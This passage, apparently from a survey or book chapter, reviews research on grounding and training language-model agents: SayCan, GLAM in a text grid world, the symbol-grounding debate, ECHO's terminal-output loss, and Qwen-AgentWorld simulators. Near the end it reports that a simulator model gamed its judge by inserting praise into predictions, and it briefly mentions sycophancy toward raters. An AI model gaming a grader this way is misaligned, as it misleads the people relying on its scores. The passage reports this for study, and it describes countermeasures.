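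Nguyen and colleagues compared released models trained with reinforcement learning to released models trained with supervised fine-tuning. They predicted each trained model's outputs by linear extrapolation from the starting model's gradients, which works only if training has changed the network in a simple way. The KL divergence between the real and predicted outputs was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the four reinforcement learning models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for the two supervised fine-tuning models. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal vectors less.

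The comparison did not match the models for training data or amount of training, and it measured how much the models changed, not whether they lost skills. The results were less consistent for the number of unchanged parameters. Fine-tuning left 69.5% of one model's parameters unchanged, a larger share than in two of the four models trained with reinforcement learning.

Training a model on its own responses can still destroy skills, as OLMo 3's lower score on GSM8K shows. Random rewards are an extreme case, but InstructGPT's scores on older benchmarks also fell during both supervised fine-tuning and PPO.

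A larger change can also be useful. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Its pass@k was well above its starting model's at every number of attempts they tried. None of their models trained only on checked answers achieved this.

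## GLAM and language models trained inside a text world

While R1-Zero answered a mathematics problem, nothing outside its own text changed before the answer was scored, whereas each action a robot takes in a kitchen changes what it can do next. A language model's training text includes a great deal about kitchens, but not where the sponge is in this particular one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) supplied that information through a second network and left the language model unchanged. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) trained a language model directly on the results of its actions in a simple world, which was presented to it only as text.

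### Useful skills and possible skills

SayCan, built by Ahn and colleagues, controls a one-armed robot using a list of short skills, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. Its language model is PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. When a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", SayCan rates how useful each skill sounds by computing the probability that PaLM gives to the skill's description as the next step.

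The second network is a value function, which estimates from the robot's current view whether each skill would succeed now. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a completed skill and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, the expected return equals the probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill $k$ with the highest product:

$$k^*=\arg\max_k\;p(k\mid\text{request})\times p(\text{success}\mid s,k).$$

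Suppose no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Skill | Sounds useful | Can succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

With PaLM alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. The second factor makes it look for a sponge first. The program then adds that step to the text and repeats the calculation, and picking up the sponge now has a good chance of success.

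Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 requests in a mock kitchen. A plan counted as correct if two of three human judges agreed that it would fulfil the request.

| Requests | Correct plans with the value function | Correct plans without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 67% |
| 11 that depend on the current state of the robot and kitchen | 64% | 18% |
| 15 that need many steps | 73% | 67% |
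| 15 in plain, explicit wording | 93% | 93% |

The value function helped most when the right plan depended on the current situation, for example when the robot might already be holding the can it had to deliver. This group of requests is small, with seven correct plans with the value function and two without it. Ahn and colleagues write that grounding nearly doubled performance, but over all requests, failures roughly halved by these figures. In another version without a value function, PaLM wrote a plan freely and a program matched each step to the nearest skill. This version planned correctly for 74% of requests. With the value function, the robot carried out 74% of requests, but the researchers don't report an execution rate without it.

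PaLM stayed frozen throughout. If the robot dropped a can, the next value estimates might reflect this, but PaLM would still rate the same skills the same way. All of the system's information about consequences was in the second network.

### A language model as the player

Carta and colleagues used the language model itself as the policy and updated it based on the results of its actions. Their method, GLAM (grounded language models), trains FLAN-T5, a 780-million-parameter model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model acts in a text version of BabyAI, a research platform where a player moves around a grid containing keys, balls, boxes and doors.

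The player sees only part of the room, and the program describes that part in sentences such as "You see a yellow box 2 steps left and 1 step forward". The six commands are turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle, which opens doors. The state is the true layout of the room, the observation is the description, and each action is a whole command. FLAN-T5's input lists the six commands, the goal, the last three observations and the two commands given between them.

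The model does not write its command freely. For each command $a$, the program multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get a score $q(a)$, then divides by the total for all the commands:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{q(a)}{\sum_{a'}q(a')},\qquad q(a)=\prod_j p(w_j\mid x,w_{<j}).$$

Here $x$ is the input and $w_j$ is the $j$th token of the command. Suppose the two tokens of "go forward" have probabilities 0.2 and 0.25, which gives a score of 0.05, and the scores of the other five commands add up to another 0.05. The model then goes forward half the time, although 90% of its probability was on text that isn't a command. Choosing only among the commands avoids the malformed output that stalled the search model in *What Broke & Why*, but the network has to run once for every command at every step.

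A player that reaches the goal after $N$ steps, with a limit of $H$, receives

$$r=1-0.9\,\frac{N}{H}.$$

Finishing in 20 steps out of 100 earns a reward of 0.82, and failing earns 0. The researchers multiplied these rewards by 20 during training. The program determines the reward by checking the room, so no reward model or human judgement is needed. PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, then makes commands more probable if they led to more reward than a value estimate. A command's probability comes from the model's token probabilities, so each update changes how FLAN-T5 predicts words.

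### How much the pre-trained model contributed

Carta and colleagues trained the model for 1.5 million steps on a mixture of tasks: going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, doing two things in order, and unlocking a door. Each room also contained eight irrelevant objects. GLAM's success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version of the same network that kept only the pre-trained word vectors ended below 20%, as did a small network designed for text games. A PPO player that received the grid as numbers rather than sentences almost reached 40%.

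The overall success rate somewhat overstates the model's ability, because easy tasks finish sooner and so make up a larger share of the completed attempts. In the per-task results, the trained model mastered going to objects and picking them up, and it improved at the tasks with two objects. It did not learn to unlock a door reliably, which requires finding the key of the right colour, carrying it to the door and using the toggle command.

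Before training, FLAN-T5 already put most of its probability on turning and moving when given a navigation goal. It sometimes favored the wrong direction, but PPO corrected such errors in fewer than 100 updates. By contrast, the models that never learned the film quotation put too little probability on it to begin with. Training may have failed on the locked door because an untrained model would rarely complete the whole sequence, and so would receive little reward to learn from.

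The benefit of pre-training also depended on the form of the output. When Carta and colleagues kept the pre-trained network but replaced its word predictions with six new outputs, one per command, it needed about 250,000 steps to overtake networks with no pre-training. The network's useful knowledge was apparently easiest to use through its word predictions. Size mattered too, since pre-training seemed to give an 80-million-parameter version little advantage.

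### New objects, new tasks and new words

The researchers then tested the model without training it further. Replacing the objects with ones absent from the training tasks, such as trees, made no difference. Replacing nouns and adjectives with invented words, as in "faze dax", lowered the success rate by 13%.

The model did much worse when the change affected what it had to do, or the names of the commands:

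- For "pick up A, then pick up B", a new combination of familiar tasks, the success rate was 12%, compared with 7% for FLAN-T5 before training and 5% for random commands.
- When synonyms replaced the commands, for example "move ahead" for "go forward", it was 12%. This was better than the original FLAN-T5's 1% but a drop of 87% from the usual setting.
- In French, the model reached an object only 2% of the time, while random commands succeeded 30% of the time. FLAN-T5 had seen French in pre-training and could translate simple sentences.

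Carta and colleagues interpret the synonym result as a sign that grounding one word partly grounds similar words, but the gain is small, and they suspect that the model had overfitted to the exact commands. Word order also caused trouble. In one test situation, the model learned to choose the correct direction when the goal joined two steps with "then", but came to favour the wrong one when the same goal used "after" and named the steps in reverse order.

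Another experiment reversed two commands during training, so that "turn left" turned the player right and "turn right" turned it left. The model did worse at the very beginning, then learned about as fast as usual. It therefore learned these commands from their effects in the environment, even though those effects contradicted the text it was pretrained on.

### Acting against imitating

The comparison between online training and imitation used a single task, going to an object. One model trained with PPO for 400,000 steps. Two others learned by behavioural cloning, each from 400,000 recorded steps. One of them imitated the PPO-trained model, and the other imitated a hand-written program that always succeeds.

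| Training | Success with familiar words | Success with invented words |
|---|---|---|
| PPO in the environment | 82% | 74% |
| Imitation of the PPO-trained model | 69% | 70% |
| Imitation of a program that always succeeds | 73% | 63% |

PPO did best in both tests, even against imitation of a perfect player. This is consistent with compounding error, because a player that never fails leaves few examples of how to recover from a mistake. The advantage is less certain with invented words, where the gap between 74% and 70% is smaller than the two imitators' margins of error of 7 or 8 percentage points. Imitating the PPO-trained model produced a policy that did no worse when the words changed, so robustness to new words doesn't seem to require acting in the environment.

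Carta and colleagues' model was tiny by 2026 standards, and the computation needed to score every command limited them to one environment. They presented their work as the first study of its kind. Two years later, the survey by Zhang and colleagues treated partially observable tasks with many turns as a field of its own, and developers now train models that write their own commands in real software environments. The failures with French and locked doors are evidence about a small model with limited training, not about what current models can learn.

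Robotics has changed in a similar way since SayCan. In a later summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on combinations of images, language, the robot's position and records of its actions. This training changes the network that interprets the words, whereas SayCan kept PaLM frozen and separate.

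### The dictionary and the octopus

Carta and colleagues studied functional grounding experimentally, using success rates to measure it. An older dispute concerns referential grounding, or whether a model's words are about anything.

In his 1990 account of the symbol grounding problem, Harnad imagined a learner with only a Chinese dictionary. The entries would mean nothing to that learner, and he concluded that the symbols in a classical AI program likewise have meaning only for the people who interpret them. He proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations, including ones that capture the features shared by objects of the same kind.

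Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this connects one internal representation to another, and the same question arises about the second. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would link the word "dog" to the sight and sound of dogs. But it would still only continue records made by others, as a language model continues text. If training on text cannot make a network's representations refer to things in the world, it is hard to see why training on recordings would.

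Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) made a similar argument about language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It has never seen a coconut or a tree, so its messages about them seem to mean something only to the reader. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example when asked how to build a coconut catapult.

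Contrary to that prediction, language models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023. Their main reply is that words can get their reference through other speakers. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, who may have learned it the same way. A language model's training text comes from people who dealt with the things they described, so the model could be another link in such a chain. The text also preserves some of the world's structure. Given a few examples of colour words with their numerical codes, GPT-3 could produce good codes for other colours.

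Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this is enough, because a correspondence between two structures is easy to find, and smoke carries information about fire without being a statement about it. Their reply also does not fully answer Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. A chain of testimony does not show that the octopus intends anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière set intention and understanding aside and ask only whether a model's internal states can represent things.

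### Can human feedback supply reference?

On their account, an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and evolution, learning or training must have kept it because carrying that information was useful. The second condition explains how a representation can be wrong. Nerve cells that evolved to detect edges make an error when they respond and there is no edge, because detecting edges is their function. Under next-token prediction, the only standard for error is whether the output matches the text.

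RLHF adds a different standard, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, because raters typically judge responses partly on truthfulness. Suppose a state inside the network carries information about Paris and helps the model answer questions about Paris correctly. If training preserves that state because the answers are true, the state has acquired the function of tracking Paris, and a false answer is a failure by the standard of the training. The argument does not require the model to be accurate, just as a prey animal's alarm is about predators even though it often occurs when none are present.

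*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* (2026) challenges the second condition. It argues that a pre-trained model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in text and in raters' judgements. If every rater believes that bats are blind, a model receives a higher reward for saying so than for giving the correct answer, and training keeps the state that tracks the raters' belief.

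The two accounts predict different rewards only when raters are wrong, and in those cases the reward follows what the raters believe. The sycophancy experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that such cases are more common on harder questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could best reply that many beliefs themselves depend on the facts. If raters look up the capital of France, the reward depends on France through their belief, just as a pupil's knowledge of France can depend on France through a teacher. Human feedback may therefore support reference only on subjects that raters can check.

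Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects more generally that a theory of referential grounding is one more description in words, and that a description of a connection to the world is not the connection. This is true but seems too weak to refute such a theory. A theory of digestion can't digest food, but that is no evidence against digestion. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that certain relations hold between models and things, not that describing those relations creates them.

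A reader of their later summary raised a harder objection, that engineers also tune industrial controllers, such as one that regulates an oven, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for representation, the oven's controller represents temperature, and very simple machines have representations just as language models do. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, because they don't claim that language models understand or have minds. They also acknowledge that the right theory of content for artificial networks may differ from the one developed for animals.

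### What success in the grid world can settle

Coelho Mollo and Millière think SayCan fails the second condition. The robot moves through a real kitchen, but its successes and failures never change PaLM, so they cannot give PaLM's internal states a new function. GLAM avoids this problem because its reward changes the language model, and that reward depends on where objects are in the grid, not on anyone's beliefs about them. In a similar case, an agent learned the names of unfamiliar objects in a simulated 3D room and received rewards for carrying out instructions about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its words refer to those virtual objects.

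GLAM's tests make the case for grounding weaker for nouns. If the goal is to go to the green ball and the observation reports a green ball three steps forward, the model can succeed by matching the two phrases, whatever "ball" means. This would explain why unfamiliar nouns made no difference and invented words made little. Matching is not enough for the words for directions and distances, because the right command depends on them. Unlocking a door was the only training task that required knowing what a particular kind of object is for, and the model did not learn to do it.

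The results are therefore mainly evidence about control. They show that reward from an environment can align a model's use of "forward" or "left" with what those words do there. They give only indirect evidence about prediction, because PPO trained FLAN-T5 to choose commands, not to predict the next description of the room.

They also leave the question of reference open. In the version with reversed commands, the trained model chose "turn left" to face right, while "2 steps left" in the descriptions still meant left. The success rate does not settle whether the command had come to mean "turn right" for this model or the model had learned to use a mislabelled command.

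## ECHO and learning from what the terminal prints

GLAM trained a language model to choose commands but not to predict their results. A computer terminal responds to commands with text, which gives a model plenty to predict. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict this text as well as to earn a reward. The models predicted terminal output better and solved more tasks, but it is harder to show that the better predictions caused the extra successes.

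### One reward for many commands

Suppose a user asks a model to repair a script that summarises a folder of sales records. The model runs the script, reads an error about a missing library, installs the library and tries again. In Shrivastava and colleagues' set-up, the model writes some reasoning and then a command at each turn. A program called a harness runs the command in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and adds the printed output to the model's input. After at most 16 turns, tests check the container, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

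*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that any command may change parts of the container's state that the model cannot see. Installing a library might print one line and alter hundreds of files.

GRPO gives every token the model wrote in a rollout the same advantage. If the model deletes the sales records in turn 9 and fails, training also makes it less likely to write the sensible commands of turns 1 to 8. This partly evens out over many rollouts, because sensible commands also appear in successful ones, but successes can be scarce. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of its rollouts solved the task.

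Shen and colleagues gave partial credit by setting the reward to the fraction of tests passed, plus 0.2 for passing them all. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. But each rollout still gets a single reward, so it does not show which command made a test pass.

Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), a 2025 method, assigns credit to individual turns by comparing the actions taken from states that several rollouts of the same task share. Suppose the agent reaches the same kitchen, with the same objects in it, in four rollouts. In two it opens the fridge and later succeeds, and in the other two it leaves and fails. GiGPO gives opening the fridge a higher advantage than leaving, and adds this turn-level advantage to the one GRPO computes by comparing whole rollouts.

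*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for both GRPO and GiGPO. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 70.0% of the time after GRPO and 87.6% after GiGPO. When a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search engine, it averaged 43.9% after GRPO and 41.2% after GiGPO. Rollouts in which the model writes its own search queries may rarely return to the same state, which would leave GiGPO little to compare.

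Both algorithms use the environment's output only as context for later actions, and a mask excludes it from the loss.

### Adding the output to the loss

ECHO removes the mask from the terminal's output. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{env}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}=-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{t\in O'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $O$ contains the positions of all tokens the environment returned and $O'$ only those the terminal printed. The difference is the harness's own warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. The second term is the ordinary next-token loss from pre-training, applied to the results of the model's own commands.

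In the script example, the terminal might print that there is no module named "yaml". A model could predict the name by connecting the command with a line it read in the script two turns earlier. The token contributes to training even if the rollout later fails. Using it adds almost no computation, since the network already computes a probability at every position of the rollout.

Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ and found that those between 0.01 and 0.05 worked. They say they used 0.05 in all their main experiments, but their appendix lists 0.02 for the model that started from supervised fine-tuning. At 0.1 the policy stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2 some runs collapsed into rollouts whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task.

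This collapse probably happened because large prediction updates disturbed the policy through shared parameters, and the resulting dull output then filled the next batch of training data. The prediction loss does not directly reward the model for choosing predictable commands, because its gradient treats the commands as given.

### Results on terminal tasks

The researchers trained on 8,770 tasks in data processing, system operations and software development, keeping only those that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts. They started from three models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and a version of Qwen3-8B that other developers had fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert demonstrations. They trained each model for 500 steps with GRPO or with ECHO. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a public set of 89 harder tasks.

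| Test and starting model | Before RL | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out tasks, Qwen3-8B | 34.2% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| 100 held-out tasks, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 63.5% | 73.1% |
| 100 held-out tasks, Qwen3-14B | 35.3% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 5.6% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-14B | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

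The paper's headline result is that ECHO roughly doubles GRPO's score on Terminal-Bench. With five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the reported percentages correspond to 12 successes out of 445 with GRPO and 23 with ECHO for Qwen3-8B, and 23 and 48 for Qwen3-14B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the larger model's gain is fairly clear, but the smaller model's could be chance. The fine-tuned model gained one success, and its pass@3 fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%.

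All of these scores are low for 2026. Shen and colleagues reached 12% with Qwen3-8B and GRPO on their own training tasks. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) reached 33% with a newer 9-billion-parameter model, rewarding only outcomes. The tasks, harness and starting model all differed, so the comparison is weak evidence about ECHO's loss, but it suggests that these choices can matter more than whether the loss includes terminal output. Nobody has yet shown what ECHO adds to a model that already scores 33%.

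ECHO also provided some of the benefit of demonstrations. Plain Qwen3-8B trained with ECHO solved 63.7% of the held-out tasks, about the same as the fine-tuned version trained with GRPO (63.5%). On Terminal-Bench, ECHO closed only half the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that ECHO makes the model familiar with terminals, while expert demonstrations also teach strategy, such as what to try first and when to stop.

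### Predicting the results of another model's commands

To test prediction separately, the researchers collected 2,168 rollouts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and measured how much probability the trained models gave to what the terminal had printed. Because the rollouts came from a different model, the trained models could not do well just by memorizing their own typical behavior.

On the held-out tasks, ECHO reduced Qwen3-8B's average loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07. That is like raising the probability of each correct token from 75% to 93%. On two sets of less familiar tasks, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. GRPO alone barely changed the loss.

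This is more direct evidence about one half of functional grounding than GLAM provided, because it measures whether the model can predict what commands do. An average over tokens can still mislead, because much terminal output repeats text already in the model's input. A model could predict that text well and still be wrong about the few tokens that show whether a test passed.

### Training with no task reward

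Shrivastava and colleagues then continued training their best ECHO-trained Qwen3-8B model without the reward, using only the prediction loss, for up to 100 steps. The model still wrote commands, but the updates used no test results.

| Tasks | Rollouts used for training | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks similar to the training tasks | All | +3.8 points |
| PyTerm, mostly writing Python scripts | Only those with valid commands throughout | +10.0 points |
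| 71 development tasks, many from an earlier Terminal-Bench | Only those with valid commands throughout | +5.2 points |
| TBLite, broader work in the shell | Only those with valid commands throughout | −3.9 points |

The gains came with a model that was already competent after 500 steps of training with a reward. On unfamiliar tasks, the researchers had to discard rollouts with malformed commands, because otherwise the model could spend its training learning to predict the results of its own failures. The output also had to be closely tied to the action. A Python error often points to the faulty line, whereas a change to a system's configuration may print nothing. The model began with a success rate of about 11% on both PyTerm and TBLite, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why one improved and the other got worse.

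The table gives the best result from each run, and picking the best stopping point requires checking which tasks succeeded. Shrivastava and colleagues put the uncertainty of a 100-task average at about 2.5 points, so only the gain on PyTerm is large by comparison. PyTerm is also the only case where they describe separate tasks for training and evaluation.

### Predicting output before reinforcement learning

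Developers can also put the output into the loss earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal rollouts generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. One version of each model learned only to imitate DeepSeek's turns. Another, which they call ActObs, also learned to predict the output, which made up about 45% of the tokens. Both then went through the same 135 steps of GRPO, with no prediction loss. For comparison, the researchers also ran ECHO from each starting point. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

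| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, then GRPO | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| ActObs, then GRPO | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Imitation only, then ECHO | 5.9% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| ActObs, then ECHO | 5.9% | 20.2% | 11.4% | 24.7% |

For the smaller model, ActObs followed by GRPO beat imitation followed by GRPO at every number of attempts. For the larger model, ActObs followed by GRPO did worse on single attempts but solved 24 tasks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 21 for imitation followed by GRPO. That 3.4-point lead is slightly less than two combined standard errors.

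This was also an outside test of ECHO, and the results were mixed. Starting from the 8-billion-parameter imitator, ECHO scored 2.7 points below GRPO on single attempts, with a standard error of about 0.5 on each score. On aider-polyglot, a set of code-editing tasks, it scored 2.1 points above GRPO. Shrivastava and colleagues also found almost no gain on Terminal-Bench for their fine-tuned model. Adding the terminal's output to the loss during reinforcement learning may therefore help most when a model has not yet imitated an expert at the terminal.

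Zhang, Makhija and colleagues were mainly interested in exploration. GRPO had the same narrowing effect on the 8-billion-parameter imitator that Yue and colleagues found in other models. It raised the imitator's pass@1 from 9.2% to 12.3% but lowered its pass@16 from 24.7% to 23.6%. The ActObs model's pass@16 rose from 22.5% to 27.0%.

After GRPO, the two models were about equally sure how to begin a command, but the ActObs model stayed less certain about the later parts, such as file paths and numerical settings. One task required starting a virtual machine, and the default memory of 128 megabytes was too small. Only the ActObs model trained with GRPO solved it. In the successful attempt, the model tried 128, then 512, then 1,024.

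More randomness doesn't reproduce the effect. When the researchers raised the imitator's sampling temperature until its choices varied as much as the ActObs model's, it solved no additional tasks. Raising the weight on prediction from 0 to 1 during fine-tuning increased pass@8 after GRPO from 21.0% to 23.6% but lowered pass@1 from 12.3% to 11.0%.

### Trying the actions an expert did not take

An expert's demonstrations rarely show what follows a mistake, so the errors of a model trained to imitate them can compound. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to collect this missing experience without using a reward. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, carries them out and records what happens. For example, where the expert entered a valid date on a flight-booking page, the model might enter an invalid one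 and receive an error message.

Their first method trains the model to predict these results and then to imitate the expert. They tested it on eight environments with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it beat imitation alone in every case. With Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate rose from 47.3% to 58.6% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 80.5% to 85.9% on ALFWorld, and from 4.9% to 8.5% on a set of website tasks. On WebShop, the method beat imitation alone even when it used an eighth of the demonstrations and imitation used all of them.

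Their other method, self-reflection, has the model compare results and explain why the expert's action was better. For example, a red shirt at \$30 exceeds the shopper's \$20 limit, while a blue one at \$15 does not. The model then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. This worked better than prediction for planning trips within constraints, where Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 17.2% of the time after imitation, 25.0% with prediction and 32.2% with self-reflection.

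The benefit of the explanations seems to depend on real results. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those explanations lowered its WebShop score from 47.3% to 25.0%. Self-reflection, which used the results of trying alternatives, raised the score from 47.3% to 58.2%.

In the three environments where training continued with GRPO, models that started with early experience finished ahead of those that started with imitation alone. The method does not need rewards, but it still needs demonstrations and a way to return to the same point and try something else. This is easy in a simulated shop but not in a real one, which would ship the items the model ordered as a trial.

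### Output that is not worth predicting

Much of what a terminal prints is specific to one machine at one moment, such as process numbers, timestamps, file sizes and the random names of temporary files. Learning these details gives a model nothing it can use elsewhere, and the tokens it cannot predict have the highest loss.

Lu and colleagues address this objection with a method called PaW, which changes the loss. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the gradient on the score of a token with probability $p$ has size $1-p$. For a token of random digits with $p=0.01$, that is 0.99, almost the maximum. PaW uses $1-p$ as the loss instead, which reduces the gradient to $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 for the same token. It also ignores tokens that already have a probability above 0.2, concentrates on results that followed uncertain actions, and reduces the weight on prediction as the success rate rises.

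They added this loss to GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and ran several controls:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| PaW with the usual loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| PaW with results paired with the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| PaW with random tokens in place of results | 69.8% | 60.8% |

With the usual loss, prediction did more harm than good, which seems to conflict with ECHO's results. The difference in weights may explain part of the conflict. PaW's weight is close to 1 when most rollouts fail, about twenty times ECHO's, and ECHO also did badly at higher weights. The environments differ too, since Lu and colleagues ran no terminal tasks.

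PaW helped most where GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. On WebShop with GRPO alone, Llama-3.2-3B hardly ever earned a reward, so the training signal collapsed and the model finished at 4.0%. With PaW, it began to succeed occasionally, GRPO could then reinforce those successes, and the model reached 62.2%.

The objection looks weaker in the terminal than it first seems. ECHO's prediction loss levelled off between 0.05 and 0.10 per token during training, so most of the output on the training tasks must have been predictable. Random tokens also have a limited effect on average. Once a model gives each possible digit a probability of one in ten, the updates from different digits cancel over many examples and leave only noise. When Zhang, Makhija and colleagues removed repeated lines and other routine text from the output before fine-tuning, pass@1 was 7.2%, against 7.9% with the full output,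 a difference within the margin of error. This filtering brought no benefit, though it removed text that was too easy to predict rather than text that was too hard.

### Does better prediction cause better decisions?

Shrivastava and colleagues show that ECHO improves prediction of terminal output and raises scores in most of their comparisons with GRPO. They argue that better prediction leads to higher scores, because a model that has learned which output follows which command should be better at choosing commands that reveal useful information or repair errors.

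Their own measurements fit this only loosely. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's success on the held-out tasks by 20 points while its predictions hardly changed, so a model can improve a great deal without predicting better. Prediction also improved more for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-14B on all three sets of tasks, yet Qwen3-14B gained more on Terminal-Bench. In the fine-tuning experiments by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, imitating DeepSeek's turns raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 2.7% to 9.2%, even though its predictions of terminal output became worse than the original model's.

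The extra loss might instead help by keeping the network from specialising too narrowly, so that it continues to try varied commands. A control by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues is compatible with this explanation. When they replaced the terminal output in the fine-tuning data with logs unrelated to the commands, the model scored 7.9%, the same as with the real output. Plausible but wrong output from other rollouts cut the score to 3.7%. However, they report these controls only for the stage before GRPO, and the advantage of ActObs appeared after GRPO.

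The better evidence for a causal link comes from outside the terminal, in the ALFWorld experiment by Lu and colleagues. Correct results added 7.9 points to GRPO's score, while mismatched results added 2.2. If the content of the extra text didn't matter, the two gains should have been about equal. ECHO's trials without a reward also support a causal link, because the model trained only on prediction, but the large gain was on one set of tasks and from one starting model.

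An equivalent test for the terminal would run ECHO with each command's output swapped for another command's. If the gains disappeared, they must depend on pairing each command with its correct output. Even then, the model might not be using its predictions to choose commands. Training on correct pairs could improve how the network represents files and errors without the model predicting a result before it acts.

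## Qwen-AgentWorld and language models as simulated environments

If a language model could predict terminal output accurately enough, another model could practise on its predictions, with no real computer to set up or damage. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team introduced two language models built for this purpose, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The models simulate seven kinds of software environment: terminals, software projects, web search, tools that a model calls through a standard interface, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Phone and computer screens appear as text descriptions rather than images.

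### Predicting the next observation

At each turn, the simulator receives a description of the environment, $c$, along with all the observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far. It then writes the next observation:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}=f_\theta(c,\,o_{\le t},\,a_{\le t}).$$

In one example by Zuo and colleagues, an agent, meaning the model that chooses the actions, tries to start a small web server, requests a page from it, and passes the reply to a program that formats data. The server never starts because the computer lacks Node.js, so nothing answers the request. The request tool is running in silent mode, so it prints no error, and the formatting program receives empty input and prints a particular Python error. The simulator reasons through these steps and then writes that error.

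A real computer produces this error by running programs. The simulator runs no programs and stores no files, so it has to infer the computer's state from the text of the exchange. In another example, it predicts the size of a file by counting the 53 characters that an earlier command displayed.

The description can also specify how the simulated computer should behave. In one description, only 2 GB of disk space is free, so a large installation should download normally and then fail while unpacking.

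### Training a simulator

The team collected more than 10 million records of interaction with real environments. The first training stage continued pre-training on records like these and on texts about subjects such as law and medicine, because simulating a hospital's software, for example, requires medical facts. For tools that just repeat the request they receive, the loss covered only 5–10% of the tokens in their replies.

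In the second stage, the team used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on 7,094 examples of reasoning about an action's effects before predicting the observation. A general-purpose reasoning model wrote three versions of each example, and the team kept the best one if a judge model scored it highly enough.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on single predictions. The state was the history up to and including the agent's command, and the simulator's action was the whole predicted observation. A judge model scored the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality, and the reward was five times the average score. For some examples, a program checked the prediction and gave it a score of 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's scores and the program's checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.

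The simulator learned to exploit the judge by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The program's checks helped counter this because praise cannot change their result. The team also told the judge to require an exact match when the history fully determines the output.

### Scores against real observations

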